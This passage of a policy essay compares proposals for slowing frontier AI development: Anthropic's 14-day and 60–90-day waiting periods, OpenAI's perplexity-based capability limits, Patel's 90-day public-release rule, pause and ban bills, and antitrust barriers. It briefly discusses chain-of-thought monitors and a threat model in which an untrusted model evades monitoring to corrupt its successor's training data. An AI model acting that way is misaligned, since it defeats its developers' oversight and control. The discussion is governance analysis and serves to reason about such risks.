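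By contrast, in Lifland's model, postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the postponement, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than the one it replaces. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Anthropic could lose much of its lead in six weeks with little effect on when somebody builds a dangerous model.

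The 14-day rule has two weaknesses that a longer period would share. First, Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and the distinction is hard to make. A better monitor, for example, makes agents safer and also lets a company run more of them. Second, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a software engineer who distrusts the whole campaign, points out that Amodei names nobody to check what the new model does during those two weeks. Embedded evaluators could do this if Anthropic gave them the records. Still, Anthropic had allowed one day for checks before staff began using Mythos Preview in February, so 14 days is a real improvement.

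### Pachocki's common limits

Eight days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a capability level that none of them would exceed until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives his example of such progress, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes down before it acts.

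The limit would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate its score:

1. Take the probability the model gave to the token that did come next.
2. Take the natural logarithm of that probability and reverse the sign.
3. Average the results over a long text the model has not seen before.

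The average is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Lower scores are better for both. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely answers.

OpenAI published scores for models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on some of its internal code. The abilities in the table come mostly from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The third column converts each score into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

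| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of correct token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | Roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol's base model |
| Unnamed OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematics problems |
| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects something transformative |

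The first ChatGPT and a model that does new mathematics score ten percentage points apart. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, so a limit at 0.70, for example, would be a guess about where the danger begins. It would still have advantages over a limit on compute. Perplexity also falls when training methods improve, whether people or AI found the improvements, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning has taught the model to act as an agent. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so he wants a limit in place before then.

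Perplexity misses most of what happens after pretraining. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists Pachocki's own caveats, including that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without changing its score. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score could therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released up to late 2025. Scores are also hard to compare between companies that divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could publish a comparable score only because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test data.

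PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he left open how to measure the safety milestone and who would verify it. So far, OpenAI has given up only some secrecy, by publishing scores that developers normally guard as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Publishing them is a useful first step towards the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh modelled, even if perplexity turns out to be the wrong measure.

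Anthropic had not published its own scores by early December. Thezvi thinks securities law may be part of the reason, since the company was in a quiet period after its share sale until 14 December, and shareholders could ask why such an important number was missing from the prospectus. If he is right, going public has made it harder for Anthropic to share safety information quickly.

### Patel's rule: release the model first

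Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, accepted Amodei's waiting period but proposed in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had that model for at least 90 days. A company could take time before release to make the model honest and build safeguards, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research.

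He mainly argues that a data centre building the next generation of AI is the most dangerous place to put an untrusted model. If monitors can't catch the model helping a customer make a weapon, he says, they won't catch it corrupting its successor's training data. He also thinks public use would help companies improve alignment, alert governments to what is coming, weaken the race, and stop one company from secretly gaining enormous power.

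The table uses Mythos Preview to show how differently the proposals would work. It assumes that each waiting period starts on 24 February, when staff got the model. Patel treats Fable 5 as the public counterpart of Mythos Preview, and the table uses the same pairing, although Fable 5 was a newer model.

| Rule | Earliest use in building a successor |
|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 24 February 2026 |
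| Anthropic's 14 days | 10 March |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May |
| Patel's 90 days after public release | 7 September |

Patel's rule would have delayed this use by more than six months if Anthropic had kept to the same release date. But Anthropic would probably have released the model sooner, because its researchers could not have used their best model while it worked on safeguards. The rule's main weakness is that it gives a developer a new reason to release a model before safety is settled, and this reason grows stronger as the model becomes more useful for research. Anthropic already accepted crude safeguards to get Fable 5 out quickly. Requiring a regulator to approve the safeguards before the 90 days began could reduce the problem, but the regulator would then face pressure to approve them quickly.

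### Whether companies will keep their best models inside

Patel wants the rule because he expects leading companies to stop releasing anything close to their best models. He thinks releasing them will become more burdensome and less rewarding. When progress speeds up, a three-month lead over the public version means a larger gap in ability than it used to. A release also takes work that doesn't advance research, such as building classifiers, designing products, arranging secure hosting with cloud companies, dealing with lawyers, and training the model to make slides. If each release threatens another group of jobs, it may also provoke the public and the government. The money from selling today's model also looks small compared with what a company could earn by reaching superintelligence first.

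The risk of misuse supports Patel's prediction more than it supports his rule. He argues that the problems a company must solve before selling a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor. This is true of misalignment but not of misuse, because a model that obeys its users perfectly could be fairly safe with a few trusted researchers and very dangerous with millions of strangers, some of whom want to make weapons. A company could honestly conclude that such a model was fit for internal work but not for sale, and this will happen more often as models become more capable.

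Keeping a model internal does not protect it from theft. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose interview with Patel is the subject of *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), thinks that if a company built a very powerful model and delayed deployment for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the model or the methods behind it would leak. A company that releases a model through its own servers does not hand over the weights, so theft is no reason to avoid a release. Theft is a problem for every proposal that involves waiting, including Patel's, because a thief would not follow the waiting period. Anthropic's decision to improve its security before training the next model makes sense for this reason.

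The best reason to doubt that companies will soon withdraw from the market is that customers pay for their research. Anthropic could use its savings to withhold its best models for some time, but it would lose revenue if Google or OpenAI sold something clearly better. Investors might replace that revenue if they believed a company was close to superintelligence, but they would have to judge this without seeing the product.

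A company can also sell a weaker model and keep the best one, as Anthropic did in the spring. This seems the most likely outcome, and it would satisfy both the creditors and the researchers. Anthropic cites misuse, rather than the value of internal research, as the reason for its current hold on general releases, but outsiders would find it hard to tell the two reasons apart.

### Calls for a pause, a treaty or a ban

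Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, then use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Stopping first would show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than any American lead over China.

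Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that developers can build it safely. But his own figures support Lifland's case. In November he put the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the extra year or two he wants for alignment work would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too or export controls held it back. He supports tighter chip controls, and in September he proposed that governments try to coordinate with China, though Lifland complains that the second essay says little about this.

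They also disagree about what a regulator should limit. Amodei would let a model pass a capability threshold if safety had improved enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can yet reliably judge how dangerous a given model will be, so companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). The Project prefers to cap the compute companies may use for AI research, which an inspector could check without judging any model. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report somewhat supports their view, since even specialists with access disagreed about what the evidence established.

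The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The argument for a ban is that waiting 90 days before building such a system does not help if nobody knows how to control it, and that elected representatives have a better claim than a few companies to decide whether anyone should take the risk. A ban would also remove the commercial reward that makes developers hurry.

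An American ban would be hard to write and enforce. Models already surpass nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics while failing at tasks a child can do, so a court would have to decide which abilities count. The ban also would not bind China, although it might make a treaty easier to propose. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, made a similar criticism of Amodei's plan, saying that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. By Lifland's estimates, Yoon is largely right, at least for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

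### The case that the rules are needless or self-serving

Other critics object to giving governments this power at all. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The objection deserves an answer because the Pentagon had punished Anthropic that same year for setting limits on Claude. An agency that can block any frontier model could use the power against a company the president dislikes. Amodei's law would require a defined administrative process for blocking a model, which helps, but the protection would depend on the courts.

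Some sceptics think ordinary law is enough. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed whether product liability would suffice, how much an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures, and Nathan Lambert's view that nobody can measure where the frontier is. If Lambert is right, Amodei's and Pachocki's rules would be hard to apply, because both depend on deciding which models are ahead. Liability works tolerably when a model deletes a customer's files but badly after a catastrophe, because a bankrupt company cannot pay for the damage.

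The charge of self-interest predates these proposals. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of using fear-mongering to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would hurt Anthropic's competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. Sincere people can still favour rules that benefit them, so the effect of the rules matters more than the motive.

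Tech Trenches makes the fullest version of the charge. It argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic had already told investors in its October filing that it was delaying a new base model for "more than a month", so the news on 30 November partly repeated this for a different audience. The products that bring in money arrived on schedule. Tech Trenches also argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford testing and evaluators, while a smaller rival trying to reach the frontier may not be able to.

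The argument about smaller rivals holds for testing and evaluators but not for the waiting period. The company that relies most on AI for its research loses the most by waiting, and that company is more likely to be the leader than a challenger. Rivals below the frontier could keep working and catch up. A waiting period would therefore be a strange rule for Anthropic to choose if it only wanted to protect its position.

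Anthropic's lobbying in Washington is more damaging. In October the press obtained a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents, which is close to the opposite of what Amodei asked for six weeks later. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and predicts that the company will keep opposing strong laws whatever its staff write. Thezvi, in *AI #191*, also found the draft troubling but thought Amodei's later response was better than the company's first explanations.

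Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which would test the company's intentions much better than an essay.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the stock market

In September Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call to slow down, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it "points towards the right path forward", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on one index of coding agents. A Google employee, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google had presumably planned these releases before Amodei wrote his appeal,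 but it did not visibly delay them.

Meta released Muse Wonder in October with excellent benchmark results, which thezvi found suspicious in *AI #190* and later judged oversold. Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House accord, while SpaceX kept renting Anthropic the chips that Anthropic needs. No coverage of Amodei's second essay mentions any of the three companies matching the 14 days. His "race to the top" had worked quickly for outside evaluators, which Altman promised within a day. A waiting period is a bigger sacrifice, and no other company had matched it by early December.

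The essay did not hurt Anthropic's share price. The shares had fallen below the $83 offering price the week before it appeared, during a wider fall in AI stocks, but on the morning of 30 November they were up about 8 percent at $98.85. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay. The delay had also been described in the filing, which investors had been able to read for a month. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, which fits the previous week's low better than Monday's price of $98.85, when it was worth nearly $1.8 trillion. Investors most likely saw six weeks as a small cost, so Anthropic can learn little from their reaction about how they would take a delay of a year.

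### Why the companies can't simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes it hard for Altman, Amodei and Hassabis to agree on a slower pace, even if all three want one. Any company may delay its own model, but the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products might well count. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

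*Coordinated Pausing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work too, and everyone resumes once adequate precautions are in place. The legal difficulty is the competitors' promise to stop at the same time, which could look like a cartel, whereas a company that stops because its own model failed is acting alone. In the mildest version, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure, which is legally safer but leaves every company free to carry on.

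Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, a Romanian report based on Associated Press coverage, says he wanted the government to consider waivers that would let American companies set safety standards together without breaking antitrust law. Pachocki's common limits would probably need such a waiver, since developers would be promising one another not to build better models. Amodei's and Patel's waiting periods would not need one if Congress imposed them, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement.

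Agreements on how to test models or report incidents carry less antitrust risk than agreements on speed, so companies can make them first. Antitrust law also does not prevent a company from slowing down on its own and publishing enough for rivals to see that it has. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's perplexity scores are both steps of this kind, but Anthropic has not published comparable scores and OpenAI has not announced a waiting period.
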